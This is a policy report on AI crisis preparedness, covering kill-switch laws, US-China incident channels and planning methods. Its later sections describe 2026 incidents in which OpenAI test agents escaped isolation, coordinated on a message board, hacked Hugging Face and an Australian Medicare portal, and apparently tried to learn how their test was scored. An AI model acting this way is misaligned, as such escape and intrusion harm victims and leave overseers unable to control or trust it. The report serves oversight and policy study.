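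The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days, which should persuade it to comply. But the small British firm falls far below the threshold, and the developer the bill does cover can't access the rented machines.

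Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that government could use such a power fast enough to stop a cyber attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and stop competing to exceed it. His first objection is strong if an attack lasts an hour, but weak if it lasts weeks. The second could apply to almost any safety rule, and whether it is right here depends on how much companies would do for safety without the law.

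British politicians have proposed a power over data centres that fits the hypothetical case better. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, "in the event of an AI security or operational emergency". Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, ministers would give as much notice as possible so that operators could challenge an order in the High Court. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

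The British government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, reports the government's reason: the same models would probably still be available or under development abroad. This is a good objection to a British power used alone, but Ireland and Singapore could make it too. If each country waits for the others, none will have the power to stop its part of the agent.

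Such a law takes time to pass, even when it can be added to an existing bill. The cyber security bill was before the UK Parliament by November 2025, and parliamentary records show that it was still in committee in the House of Lords in September 2026.

Chatham House proposes that each government prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when fixed conditions are met. Officials could then demand data on reasonable grounds, impose temporary restrictions on an AI system and contact other governments through agreed channels. Because a government could abuse these powers, courts would set limits and strict transparency rules would apply. Automatic triggers avoid an argument about whether an emergency has begun, but they can be wrong. It would be safer if a trigger only made the powers available and a named official decided whether to use them.

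Court review also takes time. If the cloud company can go to court before it has to obey, the six hours may pass before a judge has reviewed the case. A law could instead require the company to obey immediately, guarantee a court hearing within a few days, and end the order automatically unless the judge extends it. The company would have less protection at the start, so the law would need to provide compensation if the shutdown was unjustified.

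### A job for the safety institutes

Whoever gives the order will need technical advice that the public and the courts can trust. Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis, with some of their staff working close to political leaders. The institutes already have research partnerships and agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Politicians would have to settle the institutes' disputes with rival agencies, provide stable funding and make sure people accept the institutes' authority.

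The institutes are better suited to confirming a danger than to ordering a halt. They depend partly on developers' goodwill and might lose it if they also gave the orders, whereas a minister or judge can answer for the consequences of closing a data centre. In the Friday attack, an institute would need experts on call at night and a duty to report what it found, including when it couldn't tell whether the agent was acting by itself.

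### China's emergency framework

China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law covers four phases, which Zhang and colleagues list as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the national emergency plan named AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. Guidelines issued that September sort AI security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend what providers should do in each phase.

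AI companies' safety policies, with their if-then commitments, belong mostly to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They think China should require them from its leading developers, because Chinese rules so far mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. None had done so, though several other signatories had not either.

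The Chinese framework covers emergency response and recovery, which the companies' policies mostly leave out, but it includes little on testing for catastrophic abilities.

In early 2026, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, Chinese regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. They cited data security, and China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete important information. The episode gives some indication of how quickly Chinese regulators can act. But the order applied to bodies the state controls, so it couldn't remove the software from private computers, and it didn't test whether Chinese authorities could stop an agent running abroad.

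### Choosing what to build first

No government can prepare everything at once. In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tested a method for choosing what to prepare, described in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They looked for government capabilities that would be useful across many different crises, without estimating how likely each crisis is. Governments normally rank risks by likelihood and harm and prepare for the worst of them. Britain, for example, used that approach to prepare for influenza, but then faced COVID-19.

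The researchers began with four kinds of threat: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives up to eight scenarios per threat. The finished library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

They listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action and a target, such as containing an AI system already deployed. For each scenario, raters asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The raters then wrote down their reasons before scoring its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales.

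The researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Across 28 scenarios, that covers 364 of 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, or 20 per cent. They also tried AI models as raters, which they say would need checking against expert judgement.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set its priorities. A government could therefore start on both before deciding how much risk it was willing to accept. The ranking changed when capabilities counted only if they would alter the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share.

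Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed to be prepared before a crisis. The researchers put the gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyber attacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could do more.

Most worryingly, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, its chance of having all 12 would be only about 28 per cent (0.9¹²). The researchers conclude that a state with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". That may be too strong, because stopping the agent in Virginia and Ireland but not in Singapore would still slow the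 attack and give some hospitals time to protect themselves.

Mengesha and colleagues describe their assessments as "arguably underpowered" and treat the ranking as tentative. They don't claim that the scenarios or ratings are representative, and another team might have chosen different ones. If no government has tried a measure, the rating of whether it would work is an informed guess. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they don't show what any particular country can do.

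They still recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. The case for these steps doesn't depend much on the exact scores. A hospital under attack on a Friday evening needs to know which office to call, and that office needs a working phone number for the cloud company in Singapore.

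## Would communication channels hold in a crisis?

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into the control computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses but can't tell from their records whether anyone in Washington ordered it. An incident channel is meant for this situation. It is a standing line through which governments or companies warn one another of serious AI incidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in a November article, quoted by The Straits Times, that without such a channel it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

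### What a warning has to contain

The two governments would have to agree beforehand on which incidents to report. Mengesha points out that the IAEA has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials in a hurry don't have to argue about what "serious" means. AI has no equivalent, and one would be hard to write because a single failure can begin as a software fault and end as a hospital closure.

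They would also need a deadline. If the deadline is short, the sender will have to write before it knows everything, so the rules should allow an incomplete first message and later corrections. The message has to reach someone on duty who understands it, can alert the engineers and can quickly reach the country's leaders.

Then the recipient has to believe it. In an invented example, China's leaders start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to report 90 per cent of accidents. But they know that a real attacker might also report an "accident", to delay their response. What they should conclude depends on how often they think an attacker would do that:

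| Chance that an attacker sends a false report | Chance of an attack, after a report | Chance of an attack, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

If attackers falsely report accidents as often as honest governments report real ones, a report gives the rival no reason to change its mind. If attackers rarely do so, a report is very reassuring, but its absence makes an attack seem more likely. This is dangerous when the rival overestimates how reliably the sender reports accidents. Suppose Washington reports only half of all accidents because American companies are slow to inform it, while Chinese leaders believe it reports more. Each unreported accident would then leave Chinese leaders 69 per cent sure that they were under attack, compared with 20 per cent if there were no channel. A government should therefore not promise more warnings than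 its companies' reporting allows it to give.

A report is most convincing if an attacker would lose something by sending it. For example, American officials could list the addresses and stolen passwords the agent is using so that Chinese engineers can lock it out. An attacker wouldn't want to give up its access, though it might surrender part of it and keep the rest.

Such a list also eases the problem of secrets, because it reveals little about how the model works. But to confirm the list, China would still have to admit which of its power company's computers an outsider had entered. Mengesha suggests tiered access and delayed release for sensitive information. Here, the governments could immediately exchange what the engineers need, and share the cause of the failure later with a smaller group.

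### The line between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known crisis line after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to the line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It connected teleprinters, though people often picture it as a red telephone. Written messages are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters, and they give leaders time to think.

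Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967, exchanging about twenty messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake them for an American intervention. An AI incident channel would do a very similar job.

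Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria. In December 1979, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter over the line that the Afghan government had invited them, and Carter publicly called this false. The hotline has carried at least one threat and one claim its recipient rejected, as well as a useful reassurance. The governments have released only some of the messages, and nobody can know whether the 1967 crisis would have gone worse without them.

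A 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia resembles the AI channel more closely. It let each country ask the other about cyber incidents through the centres they already used to exchange notices about nuclear weapons. The Obama administration reportedly used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message got through, but Russia continued to deny responsibility.

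### Did Chinese officials refuse to answer?

The American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998, but it failed its first serious test. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin waited about a week before speaking to President Clinton.

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing with 24 people on board. American officials complained that their Chinese contacts didn't return calls in the first hours. But Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, met an assistant foreign minister that evening, about twelve hours after the collision, and the two governments negotiated the crew's release within eleven days. The unanswered calls are therefore a misleading guide to how the governments communicated after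 the first day.

The 2023 case is clearer. On February 4, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon said China declined, and China's defence ministry confirmed this, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. But China did not cut off all contact. The countries' top diplomats had spoken by phone the day before, and they met in Munich two weeks later.

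In 2001, officials may have been silent at first because they couldn't speak until their leaders had settled on a position. In 2023, the silence was a protest. Better equipment would not have helped in either case. A rule that lets duty officers send basic facts without asking their leaders might have helped in 2001. Such a rule would matter more in a crisis involving AI, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in twelve hours.

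Written alerts have an advantage over calls because the recipient doesn't have to agree to talk. Johnson's note about the aircraft was useful as soon as somebody in Moscow read it. A government too angry to take a call can still read a list of addresses. But it may also refuse to report what is happening on its own side, which would leave the American company unsure whether it had stopped its agent.

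### The texts of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks that produced the US-China AI channel. Chinese state media called their exchanges before the Washington summit "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

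After the summit, the White House announced that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on risks and benefits but had only "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents, which was still a plan (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The dispute is probably only about names, but it could affect what the deal covers. If American officials later read "super intelligence incident" to mean only a failure of the most advanced models, they could exclude a cheap AI agent that disabled a hospital, even though China's version could include it.

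The governments left out more important details. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, as the Greek site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, also wanted to know who would staff each end.

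Finance officials led the talks, but soldiers may be the first to see an intrusion into a power grid as an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Unless the governments connect the two channels, a reassurance could reach the Treasury's Chinese counterpart while Chinese generals prepare a response.

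The governments also want different things from the dialogue. On September 28 China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue and, in the same answer, called for a global system of AI governance centred on the UN, as Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to its rival. An incident channel can survive this disagreement better than most arrangements, because countries can warn each other about a runaway agent without a global institution or a shared model.

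### Where to set the threshold

Experts who spoke to VOA differed on what the two governments should report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that each government notify the other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

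If an American agent copied files from a Chinese company without damaging anything, Triolo's rule would require a warning and Chan's wouldn't. Triolo's rule is better for preventing misunderstandings, because an intrusion can look like espionage long before it harms anyone. But his rule would also produce many more messages. Agents may enter thousands of websites without permission in ways that no government cares about, and staff who receive a stream of trivial notices will read the important ones less carefully.

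Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The first category could include a failure that never leaves an American laboratory. Washington would have little reason to report such a failure voluntarily, since doing so would show a rival what American companies were working on. In the second category, the government sending the message may not be responsible for the attack. If criminals used an American model against a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington could help China identify them and make it less likely to blame the US government.

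Sisson added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A workable compromise might be for technical staff to exchange routine notices under something like Triolo's rule, and alert their leaders only to harm of the kind that Chan and Sisson describe. The thresholds for routine notices could then be fairly low without involving leaders too often.

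### Did the November talks happen?

The White House had promised another exchange by November. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to a Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

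Bessent gave somewhat more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert.

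Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. No written statement included the understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

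The dialogue may have had a separate date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, gave November 27 as the date of the next round and said the two teams had been settling its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether they met that day, and no result is publicly known. At the start of December, there was no public sign that the channel had opened.

Sisson expected no breakthrough at the November summit, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks. The summit may have met these low expectations, but it did not give the engineers at the Chinese power company anyone to call.

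### From the company to the government

Washington has to know about an incident before it can warn Beijing. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at their AI safety institutes.

Existing deadlines make this slow. If a developer uses California's full 24 hours, and federal officials then spend six hours checking the report, the warning reaches Beijing 30 hours after the developer discovered the problem. The Chinese power company would probably have noticed the intruder by then. A quicker system would let the developer send the same short notice to the government and the foreign contact at the same time. The government could then add to it. Officials may dislike this because a company's message could commit the country to an explanation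 that turns out to be wrong.

Companies may hesitate to report a problem because of the risk of lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Mengesha adds that they often prefer to stay vague about what they would do in an emergency, because a clear commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Legal protection for honest early reports would reduce some of this reluctance, but it shouldn't excuse the failure that led to the report.

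The line also has to work in the other direction. If China notices the intrusion first, an American official needs to know which developer to call and what to ask for. The United States already has agencies that are each responsible for one sector of critical infrastructure, and Mengesha notes that they bring its owners and operators together through standing channels. But a general AI model doesn't belong to a single sector. If the same agent entered a bank and a water company on one evening, two agencies would each see only half of the incident.

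### A registry of plans

A phone line lets people exchange information during an emergency, but they may still discover that their plans don't fit together. Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry is meant to reveal that earlier. A public authority would run it, and the process would have four steps:

1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, including ones that cross from one field into another.
2. Each company and agency files a plan in a standard form. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
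3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans fail, and the panel revises the scenarios.

In the power company case, the American developer might file a plan to cut the agent's access as soon as a government asked. The cloud provider might file a plan to keep the agent's machines running for two days to preserve evidence. Each plan is reasonable, but together they could leave the agent active after everyone thought it had stopped. The registry's staff could spot this conflict before a crisis, and the two companies could agree to copy the machines' memory and then switch them off.

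The filings would also shorten emergency messages. A developer could report that a known scenario had begun and that it was carrying out its plan, and the others would already know roughly what that meant.

Mengesha proposes several incentives for companies to plan seriously. Good plans could bring lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. Filers could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The registry could also keep updating each filer's score, and a poor score could lead to more frequent audits or higher capital requirements.

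The bonds are the hardest of these to get right. If a cloud company has posted $10 million, and carrying out its plan would cost it $40 million in lost business, it would do better to forfeit the bond. A bond of more than $40 million would change that, but few companies would post one voluntarily. And because each filer writes its own triggers, a cautious lawyer would set them so high, or word them so loosely, that the company could never clearly be in breach. Reviewers could mark down such a plan, so the bonds' effectiveness depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

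Mengesha warns that companies could also press those reviewers to narrow the range of scenarios, while officials could press them to widen it to expand their own powers. He proposes a panel with rotating members, which would be harder for anyone to control for long, although a company with more experts than the panel may be able to influence its decisions without controlling it.

Choosing scenarios is difficult even for an honest panel. A list that is too narrow will miss a new kind of failure, but if it is too long, the filers won't prepare properly for any scenario on it. The plans also go out of date as staff leave and models change. Mengesha expects monitoring without steady funding to decay into periodic check-ins that don't warn anyone in time.

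A plan that states exactly when a cloud company will cut off an agent also shows an attacker how much the agent can do before then. Mengesha would therefore let many people see the scenarios but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them. This could work within one country or between close allies, but American companies are unlikely to give Beijing their plans, and Mengesha regards a single global scheme as unrealistic while governments distrust one another.

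A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It could start without bonds or scores, but it would mostly attract organisations that already take emergencies seriously. For the two great powers, a much smaller exchange might be enough at first. They would agree on a handful of scenarios, name the office that would answer in each, and run an exercise once or twice a year to check that someone answers.

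## How prepared were companies and governments for the AI incidents of 2026?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into private files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both intrusions did far less harm than WannaCry, but companies and governments still had to notice them, work out who was responsible, warn the victims and stop the agents.

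| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI notices | July 19 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Victim learns who did it | July 20 | September 11 |
| Authorities learn of it | By July 16, without a suspect | September 11 (the agency), about September 19 (the Prime Minister's office) |
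| Public learns of it | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 | September 24 |
| Containment | By Hugging Face before July 16, by OpenAI from July 19 to 29 | After OpenAI's warning |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents taking a cybersecurity test, but they got onto the internet, shared their findings on an improvised message board, and used exposed passwords and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

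OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to prevent the incident, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. Around May 26, one team saw an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded a shared software server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it.

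This time OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. The people in charge of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were working together, so they fixed the server and put the same agents back to work on it. Gruetzemacher has this danger in mind when he distinguishes containing a threat from removing it.

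Hugging Face did better with ordinary security work. By July 16 it had caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it, without knowing whose agents were responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If the two companies had compared records that day, they might have found the culprit three days sooner.

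OpenAI learned of its role because of a further break-in. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used access material left over from the earlier activity to get deeper into OpenAI's systems, which set off an alert. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. The two companies then established OpenAI's role in less than a day, after nine days of uncertainty.

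Finding every copy of the model took longer. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running. This took ten days even though OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers, so a government trying to stop copies at several companies would probably need longer.

OpenAI already had monitoring tools, staff on call and an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. But it says the agents' behaviour didn't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now adding rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards and who may decide to pause a model. The British health department's plan had a similar gap at the time of the WannaCry attack.

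OpenAI also had safeguards that it wasn't using in these tests. When it later ran the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it suggests that using these safeguards in internal tests would have helped a great deal.

### Who investigated OpenAI?

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had relevant expertise and a policy of refusing payment for such assessments, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

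OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues would study, kept its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope, and could remove unpublished information from their report. Their report is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of when its staff noticed or how they responded. OpenAI also writes that the agents were looking for the test's answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

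The investigators admit they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A company could agree to those terms before its next incident, when it has less to hide and the investigators have less reason to worry about seeming ungrateful.

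### The Medicare portal

Before dawn on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. It had already failed to get private data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

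Nobody appears to have noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email.

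The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach roughly 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know about it either. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days and said nothing, and for the last nine days the news had reached the Australian government but not the Prime Minister's office. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovery would have cut the delay by at least 26 days, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. The government could have avoided most of the last nine days without a new law by giving AI companies the phone number of an office that answers at all hours.

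The email needed a fast response because it described a way into a government server. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said attackers now take about 10 hours to exploit a newly detected weakness, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The email had sat unread for more than three times those 10 hours. Officials eventually took the portal offline and moved its data somewhere safer, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

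A personal relationship didn't speed up the reporting. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email and at least three weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. It's unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met, but either way, a meeting between leaders is a poor substitute for a rule requiring incident reports to go to the right people.

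### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. He complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney twelve days later.

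Kwon testified that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also attributes the delay to staff treating the breach as a technical matter and writing to their technical counterparts, and to the company trying to devise its own standard for voluntary disclosure.

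Solving these problems didn't require a scientific advance. Before June, OpenAI could have written a rule to warn victims before it had all the facts, and the government could have told the company where to send the warning. Kwon said OpenAI now warns victims this early, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it's only one case, and Australian politicians were watching the company closely at the time.

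By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A government line for AI incidents would need enough staff to handle a similar volume from a single company. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

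### What came next

The companies could already stop their own models, and they did. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on July 25. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and, after further trouble with its agents, announced a wider pause in September, as the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

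OpenAI was still working out who should decide on such pauses when it published its technical report, so executives probably stopped the model in July on their own judgement, not because an if-then commitment worked as intended. The pause also doesn't show whether a company would stop as readily if the harm were less embarrassing or a rival were closer behind.

Governments did a good deal in the same months, but some of it would have happened anyway:

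| Measure | Date in 2026 | Response to the incidents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI law | Signed July 6 | No, signed before the attack | State law |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way before July 21 | Not at the start | Investigation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | Unclear | Bill in Congress |
| Australian parliamentary AI committee | August | Not to the Medicare breach, which was still secret | Advises government |
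| Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September | Yes, to the Hugging Face attack | Investigation |
| Australian review | September to November | Yes, to the Medicare breach | Recommendations |
| White House accord | September 29 | Unclear | Voluntary |

The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, shows why the dates matter. An official confirmed it to Reuters only on September 30, after the news about OpenAI's agents, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The commission had already chosen the subject and was using its existing powers.

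The AI Kill Switch Act appeared only two days after OpenAI's announcement, so its sponsors probably had much of the text already. If so, it is the closest of the American responses to a bill prepared in advance, but it has not yet become law.

The White House accord, by contrast, seems to have been new. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them in court. He didn't name Jay Clayton to lead the government's work on superintelligence until October 4, five days after the signing, so whatever office was to oversee the accord had no leader when the companies signed. Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and the plan for external auditors may have drawn on his proposal, but the similarity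 doesn't prove that it did.

### Australia's unfinished rules

Australia went further than the United States in linking new rules to an incident. After the disclosure, its government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence and whether existing law suited AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The taskforce drew its expertise from existing bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and the AI Safety Institute, and most of its members already had relevant jobs.

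The parliamentary committee, set up in August, was ready sooner. On October 12 it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and to let companies train models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The first proposal resembles Amodei's, though again the timing is only weak evidence of influence.

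On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Under the one on reporting, the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government did not publish the findings behind it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), with legislation expected in 2027.

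Existing criminal law had little effect. Australia already prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics describes the agent as having broken no current law, but that is hard to know without an investigation or a court case. A new offence of failing to prevent such a breach might make prosecution easier, but only if someone reported the breach to the police.

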